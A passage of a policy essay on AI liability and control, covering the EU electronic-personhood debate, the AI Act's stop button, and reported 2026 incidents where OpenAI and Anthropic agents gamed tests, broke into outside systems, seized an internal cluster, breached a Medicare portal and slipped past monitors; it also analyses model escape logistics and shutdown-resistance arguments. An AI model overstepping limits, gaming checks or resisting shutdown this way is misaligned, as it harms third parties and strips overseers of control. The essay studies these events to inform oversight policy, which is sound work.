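Under the EU's product liability rules of the time, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Parliament argued in the resolution's recitals that robots which learn from their own experience could make this impossible, and that the traditional rules might not identify anyone who had to pay. For example, a warehouse robot might learn on the job to take a shortcut and hit a worker. The manufacturer could say the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner could say nobody told it to go that way.

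In paragraph 59, the Parliament asks the Commission to study six possible approaches to liability for damage caused by robots. The first five concern compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for people who pay into a fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, which the Parliament saw as a long-term option, is a new legal status that would turn the most advanced autonomous robots, if no others, into electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In paragraph 56, the Parliament says that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

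None of this depends on whether robots feel anything. The resolution defines a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature" and lists the absence of biological life as a characteristic of a smart robot. In an interview before the committee vote, published by EU Reporter as *Rise of the #robots*, Delvaux said that robots might appear to show empathy but could not feel it, and that "you should never think that a robot loves you". She compared the limited "e-personality" she had in mind to the status that lets a company sue and be sued.

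The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission* (2016), Mady Delvaux's first version of the resolution, invited a different reading from the adopted text. The two differ on several points that relate to film-derived ideas of dangerous AI.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Would have "specific rights and obligations" | Would have to make good any damage; no mention of rights |
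| Compensation fund | Could also receive investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | No such role |
| Effect of greater autonomy | Lowers other parties' responsibility | Raises the responsibility of the robot's trainer |
| Self-awareness | Asimov's laws apply to designers "until such time, if ever" that robots become self-aware | No mention |
| AI that surpasses humans | Could, within decades, challenge humanity's ability to control its creation and ensure "the survival of the species" | Possible "in the long-term"; no consequence given |

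The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to *European Perspectives on an Emergent Law of Robotics*. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), already contains the final wording on electronic persons. Members had therefore removed the references to robots' rights, robots' income and self-aware robots before the full Parliament voted. They had also removed the sentence closest to what researchers now call loss of control, but kept the reference to Frankenstein.

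### How people read it

News reports in the summer of 2016 said the EU was turning robots into electronic persons with rights. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) called the document "far more sedate" and pointed out that it was a draft report, not a bill. But the draft did contain the word "rights".

Three members explained their positions in the chamber on the day of the vote, according to the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), and two of them understood the proposal very differently. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, described electronic personality as a way to compensate victims when nobody could fully attribute responsibility to a human. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, remarked that news about robots could make people feel they were living in a science-fiction film. Although the text offered robots no rights, he objected that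 human rights belong to humans alone and that giving them to artificial intelligence goes against the order of creation.

SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a lawyers' commentary, joked that the resolution's opening made it unclear whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislator. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry* suggested that electronic persons got all the attention because catastrophising about HAL and Skynet is more fun than thinking about robot insurance. That article was published in the March 2017 issue, after the vote, but the 22-page document it describes appears to be the 2016 draft.

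It is hard to say how much the reference to Frankenstein contributed to the confusion. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave IEEE Spectrum a simpler explanation, that anyone who puts the word "person" in a draft is probably in trouble. Most of the confusion would likely have arisen without the monster, but the opening encouraged readers to imagine a person like Frankenstein's creature rather than a legal person such as a limited company.

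### The open letter and the company analogy

In the spring of 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who had written a study of the 2016 draft for the Legal Affairs Committee, drafted an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) counts 257 signatories by June, among them experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter's argument.

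1. Supporters justify the new status by claiming that nobody could prove liability for damage done by autonomous, self-learning robots.
2. The claim is wrong. It overestimates even the most advanced robots and misunderstands what self-learning and unpredictability amount to. In the English wording that Euronews (2018) quotes, it also reflects a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".
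3. The law can't model the status on a human being, because the robot would then hold human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with European human rights law.
4. It can't use the company as a model, because a company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it.
5. It can't use the trust, in which one party manages property for another, because a human trustee is still responsible in the end.

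The letter concludes that no version of the status is appropriate.

The signatories' human-rights argument was against something the Parliament had not proposed. Delvaux replied that they had read only part of her report, which was surprising because some of them had apparently contributed to it. She told reporters that the Parliament had asked only for a study of the option, and that she preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk liable for it (Hansens, *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). The signatories might fairly answer that the Parliament would not have asked for a study of an idea it considered absurd.

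A company is a legal person although nobody thinks it has feelings. The law lets it own property and owe debts so that people who deal with it know whom to sue and what assets they can claim. In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux credits an Italian law professor and a Paris technology lawyer with the idea of giving robots the same status. If a robot caused an accident and its autonomy meant that no human was liable, its legal personality would give the victim a fund to claim against. Because companies pay damages without feeling sorry, the comparison also answers an objection on RENFORCE Blog, that responsibility and damage are too bound up with human pain and emotion to transfer to robots such as those in *Bicentennial Man* and *Ex Machina*.

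But people would have to put up a robot's money, and the fund and the insurance would then compensate the victim. Legal personality would mainly add a limit on what the owner or maker could lose. If a robot with a fund of €500,000 burned down a warehouse worth €2 million, and the law let the contributors pay no more than the fund, the warehouse's owner would be €1.5 million short. The resolution would have allowed such a cap only for damaged property, not for injured people. Delvaux acknowledged in the same interview that consumer groups feared companies might take bigger risks if they no longer answered for their products. A business that wants to keep its robots' debts separate can already have a subsidiary own them, and a court can question the subsidiary's directors.

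The letter reached the right conclusion, but some of its arguments were weak. Its technical premise has held up only in part. AI systems are now far more capable than those the signatories described, and their behaviour surprises their makers, but someone still builds them, runs them and keeps the logs.

The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and its strategy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (April 2018) did not take up the idea. By October 2020 the European Parliament had dropped it. The Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which passed by 626 votes to 25, stated that AI systems did not need legal personality and asked instead for rules on claims against the people and firms that operate them.

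The EU then dealt with most of the problem through ordinary liability law. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps an injured warehouse worker more than a right to sue the robot would have. The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025.

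### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 neither creates electronic persons nor bans them, whereas some US states have passed laws against AI personhood. It places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Several of the resolution's more routine proposals have close counterparts in the Act, including automatic records of what a system did and a register of certain systems. The drafters had many other models for such rules, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they took them from the resolution.

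The kill switch also has a counterpart in Article 14, which requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which British investigators found among the Patriot crews. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

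High-risk systems include listed uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping to run critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to the products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In 2026 the Parliament and the member governments agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Cars stay mainly under their own safety legislation, so Article 14 does not directly cover self-driving cars, which the Parliament considered the most urgent case in its 2017 resolution.

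A factory robot is the kind of machine such a rule is meant for, and EU machinery law required emergency stops long before the AI Act. The robot's arm is in one place, the person at risk is usually near the stop button, and the harm ends when the arm stops. Engineers can also work out a safe state in advance, with the brakes on, the load supported and the power off.

The duty still makes some sense for recruitment software. A manager can halt the program and have staff read the applications, although this does not undo the rejections it has already sent. The duty makes less sense for the general-purpose model that the program may be built on. Pressing "stop" in one personnel department does not stop the copies serving other customers, and stopping all of them could interrupt a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks. There is no single safe state for so many uses. Being powerful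 does not by itself make the model a high-risk system, so Article 14 applies to the recruitment program and not to the model as such.

The Act deals with these models in a separate chapter, whose duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the subject that the Parliament's committee deleted in 2017. A recital to the Act refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that make copies of themselves. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, defines "loss of control" as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible sources of the risk includes deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, but not hatred of humans.

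Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to always examine four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They set risk limits in advance, test their models against them, and hold back, restrict or withdraw any model whose risks they can't bring within those limits. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's own duties still apply to it. The code largely lets each company choose its safeguards, and it doesn't prescribe a way to shut down every copy of a model under the company's control. Legislators in California and the US Congress have tried to fill that gap more directly with kill-switch bills.

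## The AI hidden in the network: a 2023 film and the 2026 break-ins

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered a risk similar to loss of control, which the EU's code of practice asked companies to examine some twenty months later. Earlier in 2023, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, where Reagan saw *WarGames* in 1983, and journalists soon connected the film with the order.

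The link between the film and Biden's order rests on one remark by Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" beforehand, "he saw plenty more to worry about". In the agency's report, which Fortune carried on the day of the signing, Reed doesn't credit the film with any part of the order. Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign, and cited the same remark as evidence. They also noted that it was unclear when Biden had seen the film, and that the order had been months in the making.

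### What the film could have changed

American cinemas began showing the film on 12 July 2023. Biden had already met civil society groups in San Francisco in June to talk about AI, and had told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings before the order was ready.

Reed described Biden's worries as largely about fakery. Biden had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could turn three seconds of someone's voice into a whole invented conversation. According to Fortune, this led him to make labelling AI-made content a priority. The film may have reinforced that worry, since the Entity also imitates a voice, but the order's labelling rules do not address an AI hiding in a network.

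Other parts of the order come closer. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the developers protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its faults. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand processors, each doing a million billion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that number. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

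The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the harm they could do. Its examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", a phrase that could describe the Entity.

The concern that AI could copy itself probably came from somewhere other than the film. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that outside testers had checked whether its GPT-4 model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and had found it ineffective at this. The testers' group, now called METR, later investigated the 2026 break-ins. On 21 July 2023 the White House published voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, which included protecting unreleased weights and testing whether models could "self-replicate". The film had opened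 only nine days earlier, too recently to be a likely source.

The film therefore can't have started the work on the order, and it is unlikely to have supplied any of the wording. It may have made Biden more impatient. On the Thursday before he signed, he let a thirty-minute review of the text run to seventy minutes, but Reed doesn't connect that with the film. The evidence of the film's influence on Biden is an undated screening and an aide's remark to a reporter, whereas for Reagan there is a dated screening, a question to a general and an answer.

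President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made developers report every quarter, but had not finalised it. The order required developers to report on their plans, tests and safeguards. Even if fully implemented, it would not have required them to tell anyone when a model got out of a test and into another organisation's computers, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

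### What escape can mean

In *Dead Reckoning*, the Entity breaks into other people's systems, spreads beyond the submarine, keeps itself running without an operator and goes unnoticed. The film treats these four events as a single escape, but an engineer would separate them because each has different requirements and leaves evidence in different places.

| Event | What it needs | Where it leaves traces |
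|---|---|---|
| An agent acts in outside systems while its weights stay at home | A connection to the outside, and either credentials or a weakness in somebody's defences | The developer's record of the agent's outputs; network logs at both ends |
| Self-exfiltration | Access to the file of weights, a large outgoing transfer, and storage elsewhere | Access records for the weights; outgoing traffic |
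| A self-sustaining copy | The weights, suitable processors, software to run them, and money or stolen access that lasts | Invoices, account records, electricity use, and processors that are busy for no known customer |
| Unnoticed use inside the developer's own systems | Credentials or a loophole that lets an agent use the developer's machines for work nobody assigned | Job records and processor use that match no approved task |

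When an agent acts in outside systems, the developer's computers still produce every step, so the developer can end an attack by stopping inference, provided somebody knows about it. Ordinary programs the agent left on other people's machines may keep running, but they can't plan new actions.

Self-exfiltration removes that control, but a person, or the model itself running in an agent program, still has to find hardware and start the copy. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published RepliBench, a set of tests that break this process into smaller tasks. The models of the time could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. Models have improved so much since then that those weaknesses can't be relied on.

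Researchers sometimes call the last event in the table a rogue internal deployment. It has no counterpart in the film, and it may be the hardest to notice. Nothing has to leave the developer's network, so limits on outgoing transfers don't help. The developer's machines already run many AI agents doing legitimate work, some of which need wide access. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to alter the records that would expose it.

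### The size of a runaway model

A large model's size limits where it could run. Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and stores each one in a single byte, which makes a file of about 1 terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so sending the file over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. To run at a useful speed, the model also has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised processors that do most AI work. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least 13 of them. An operator would probably use 16, in two standard servers, to leave room for the text that the model is working on.

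A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold 1.6 per cent of this model. It could store the rest on a big enough disk and read the weights as needed. At 5 gigabytes per second, it would take 200 seconds to read the whole 1,000-gigabyte file, and the laptop would have to read it again for every fragment of text. A reply of 500 fragments would take about 28 hours. Many large models use only some of their weights for each fragment, and if this one used 3 per cent, the reply would take about 50 minutes. That is still far too slow for an agent that has to take thousands of steps.

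Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, small enough for an enthusiast to run on a couple of very expensive desktop computers. Much smaller models already run well on ordinary laptops, but they are less capable.

In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, 16 make up 0.16 per cent of the total, possibly fewer than are idle or broken on a normal day. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 11 kilowatts, which nobody would notice on the building's electricity bill. Renting them at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $29,000 a month, and somebody would get the invoice. With no invoice to reveal it, a copy running on stolen capacity could last until the owner compared what the machines were doing with what customers had ordered.

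A frontier model of this size can't run on a household device, but it could run undetected in a poorly monitored data centre. A government worried about hidden copies would do better to ask data-centre operators for accurate records than to search the internet for them.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. One reader commented under the notice, "Literally the plot of terminator 2," and another replied, "Terminator 3, but yeah."

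The correction is partly right. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived virtual machines, so the attack, like Skynet in the third *Terminator* film, had no single source to unplug. But the agents depended on inference running on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI could have stopped at any time.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort serious warnings from routine ones, connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack material and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an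 attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal system where they weren't supposed to communicate. They also found ways to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the system, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

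The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to extract a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. Stuck agents began searching other companies' systems for solutions, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, investigating independently, counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

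Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating in a simpler way. After reading about the test online, they had concluded that a correct answer might not be enough. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Some agents recorded doubts. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on. Another paused until a fellow agent messaged it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

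The break-ins involved two of the four events, but they were not an escape like the Entity's. The agents acted in outside systems and used OpenAI's own computers, unnoticed, for work that nobody had given them. They pooled the resources of separate tests, which gave them far more computing power than any of them was meant to have. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert about unusual use of credentials reached OpenAI's security staff the same day, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access and more than nine weeks after the first message. OpenAI reports no copying of weights, but it afterwards quarantined the main model's weights and tightened access to others.

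OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed habits that training had rewarded or failed to correct, including cheating, persistence on impossible tasks and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also admitted running these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in its public product could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve it.

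### The incidents Anthropic found

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. A fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

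All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model had needed an email account to publish the package. It tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then registered without one. The same kind of identity check held models back in RepliBench, but it only delayed Mythos 5.

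Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

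Anthropic found these incidents by going through records, not through an alarm. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff came across the fourth incident while gathering records for METR. It dated from January 2026, so it had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

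In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but in September it judged the behaviour misaligned. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called the faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

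The company found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, so their behavior did not resemble the Entity's plotting. One finding does recall the film's deceptive AI. When Anthropic ran a new monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's own reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This could have happened without Mythos 5 intending to fool anyone.

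Newer models do better but are not safe. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said they believed, correctly in this case, the exercise was simulated.

### The Medicare portal

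Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. An OpenAI agent in Australia had no such instruction; its task was to research public spending on medicine.

The events are unusually well documented because a minister tabled almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June 2026, it failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Within about an hour, it had broken in and retrieved both public and non-public files.

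OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first saw the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had sent it 83 days after the breach, 54 days of which passed before it recorded the breach and 29 after. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine more days.

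OpenAI concluded that the agent had not obtained personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The government has found no evidence of a wider compromise. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "unacceptable" and complained about the delay and the choice of mailbox. Albanese ordered an urgent review and said its findings would inform the government's planned AI legislation.

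The damage was minor, but the case matters because the agent was doing office work. It treated the refusal as a technical obstacle, whereas a human researcher who couldn't find a spending figure would write to the department or leave a gap in the table. Nobody at either end was monitoring the agent, so it did not need to hide.

### Duties that would have helped

Mandatory incident reporting is the easiest policy to argue for from these events. The Medicare timeline alone would support it, and there is at least one more example. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. The wiki episode closely resembled what later happened to Hugging Face, so an early warning might have led other companies to check their own tests sooner.

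A reporting duty that applied only to deaths or very large losses would have covered none of these break-ins. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill that followed the Hugging Face incident exempts structured testing. That exemption would have excluded that incident and all four of Anthropic's. Reporting quickly can also make reports less accurate. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents quickly and had to withdraw part of its explanation six weeks later. A sensible rule would require developers to send a short notice to the victim and a named government office within days, then a full analysis when they have one. The office needs to be named because a warning sent to a general mailbox can go unread.

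Companies need logs to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened because they had kept their agents' outputs, but records read months later don't protect anyone at the time. Developers also need to monitor agents while they run, with staff who have the authority to stop them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers or at least with their review.

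Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had not released the logs Casar had requested. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) warned that changes OpenAI appeared to be making could obstruct similar investigations in future, and called for mandatory independent audits. Publishing the logs in full would be a mistake, because they contain working attacks and may contain victims' data. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check them without spreading either.

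Isolating tests would have prevented most of these incidents. Anthropic believes that its four would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's tests did have barriers, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in them, so a developer also has to attack its own barriers regularly and monitor what happens behind them. The problem extends beyond the companies' own tests. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw models from OpenAI and another laboratory exceed the permitted scope of an exercise that began on 25 July, four days after the Hugging Face disclosure. Isolation would not have helped in the Medicare case, because an agent that researches public spending needs the internet. Developers of such agents have to rely on limited permissions, live monitoring and training models to stop when a system refuses them access.

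A viewer of *Dead Reckoning* probably wouldn't come away with the idea of incident reporting or isolated tests. In the film, governments race to capture the Entity, an AI that is already loose when the story begins. One scene does hint at logging. Rows of typists copy intelligence files onto paper so that the Entity can't alter them. The modern equivalent is a log on a separate system that an agent can't edit even with administrator rights, and the capture of OpenAI's research cluster shows why a developer would want one.

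The film's best suggestion is to secure a model's weights, the real counterpart to the source code that the characters fight over. A thief with a copy could run the model but not control or destroy the original. Securing the weights protects against both self-exfiltration and human thieves, and the 2023 order had already required developers to report on it. The 2026 break-ins support a duty to secure weights only indirectly, since no known break-in included their theft. But the agents got deep into OpenAI's systems, and a developer can't undo the theft of weights by stopping a run.

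Transferring the terabyte model from the example above would take only 2.2 hours over a fast connection, whereas OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents were back on the internet. A developer can slow such a transfer by capping outgoing traffic from the machines that store its weights, and Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. A cap of 10 megabits per second would stretch the transfer to a little over nine days, still about two days less than OpenAI took to detect its agents in July.

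## Why switching off an AI is harder than pulling a plug

OpenAI had the means to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but for several days nobody there knew about it. Switching off a dangerous AI has four requirements:

1. Somebody notices the danger in time.
2. Somebody has the authority to stop the system and is willing to use it.
3. The action reaches every running copy.
4. The system does not work against the action.

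Films mostly dwell on the system's resistance.

| Film | Noticed in time? | Authority and will? | Reaches every copy? | No resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | Yes, but HAL finds out | Yes: Bowman acts alone | Yes: one set of modules | No: HAL kills the crew |
| *WarGames* | Yes | No: a shutdown would launch the missiles | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Terminator 2* | Too late | Yes | Not shown | No: Skynet starts a nuclear war |
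| *Terminator 3* | Too late | Yes | No: Skynet has no core | No: Skynet tricks the military |
| *Dead Reckoning* | After it is loose | Doubtful: governments want to capture the Entity | Perhaps, through the source code | No: it deceives its pursuers |

In *2001*, HAL's resistance is the only obstacle to shutting it down, whereas in *WarGames* and *Dead Reckoning* people have reasons not to want a shutdown. None of the five films shows a hospital or a bank that can't operate for a day without the system, which is probably a more common reason to hesitate.

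### The argument that almost any goal is a reason to stay on

The idea of pulling the plug is older than these films. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The best-known argument that this might fail comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain "drives", or tendencies, including self-protection, unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

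In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro took up the answer that roboticists often give nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. The argument has four premises:

- The robot chooses whatever action it expects to produce the most wins.
- It will win more games if it is running than if it is off.
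- It can foresee that somebody may unplug it, and it has some way to make that less likely.
- Nothing in its goal counts against using that way.

A robot that values only its chess score has a reason to prevent a roboticist from unplugging it. If the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to kill them, because killing someone doesn't lower its score. It also has a reason to copy itself to several places, so that losing one copy matters less.

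Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general form of this argument in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final aims share the same useful means, including staying in operation.

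Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9. If jamming the switch takes time worth 0.01, doing so has a value of 0.99, so the robot has an incentive to jam it even without any fear of death. Other considerations can outweigh this incentive. If jamming would lose the robot more than 0.1, because the switch is hard to reach or because the robot's goal counts jamming as a harm, the robot does better to leave the switch alone.

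Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that audience members used to stand up, red in the face, to object to this reasoning, although his nine-year-old nephew followed it without trouble. There is, however, a good objection to the premise that the system consistently pursues a goal. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, disputed that AI systems of the kind already in use are goal-seekers. Since developers train a language model instead of writing a goal into it, the same model may pursue a task persistently in one conversation and drop it in the next.

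The conclusion is also less sweeping than it sounds, even for a perfectly rational agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine how an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving those desires and another towards choices that leave less to chance. But biases across all possible goals aren't enough to predict what a system trained by a particular company will do.

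Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that learning and self-improvement would push almost every sufficiently powerful system towards one goal-seeking design. A more modest argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on that forecast. An agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown if it pursues its task steadily for as long as a run lasts, and developers train for this because customers want agents that finish the job. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a lifelong goal to keep working on tasks they couldn't solve. In tests, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats this as a reason to plan for such incidents now.

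Some self-protection is harmless or useful. A delivery robot, for example, ought to avoid driving down stairs. The Edinburgh computer scientist Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that well-engineered self-preservation need not endanger people. The difficulty is building a machine that protects itself from such accidents but still lets its owner switch it off.

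### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, looked for conditions under which a machine would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but isn't certain what that is.

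In an invented example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.1 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Switching itself off gives 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human permits the action only when it is good, so deferring gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot gains the extra 2 points only because the human knows something it doesn't, whether the action is good, and chooses accordingly. If the robot were waiting for lightning that was as likely to disable it before a good action as before a bad one, it would gain nothing.

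People do make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes permitting a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

Deferring gives more than 7 only if the human's error rate, *e*, is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, deferring gives 8.45 and the robot should wait. At 25 per cent it gives 6.25, and the robot does better to bypass the human.

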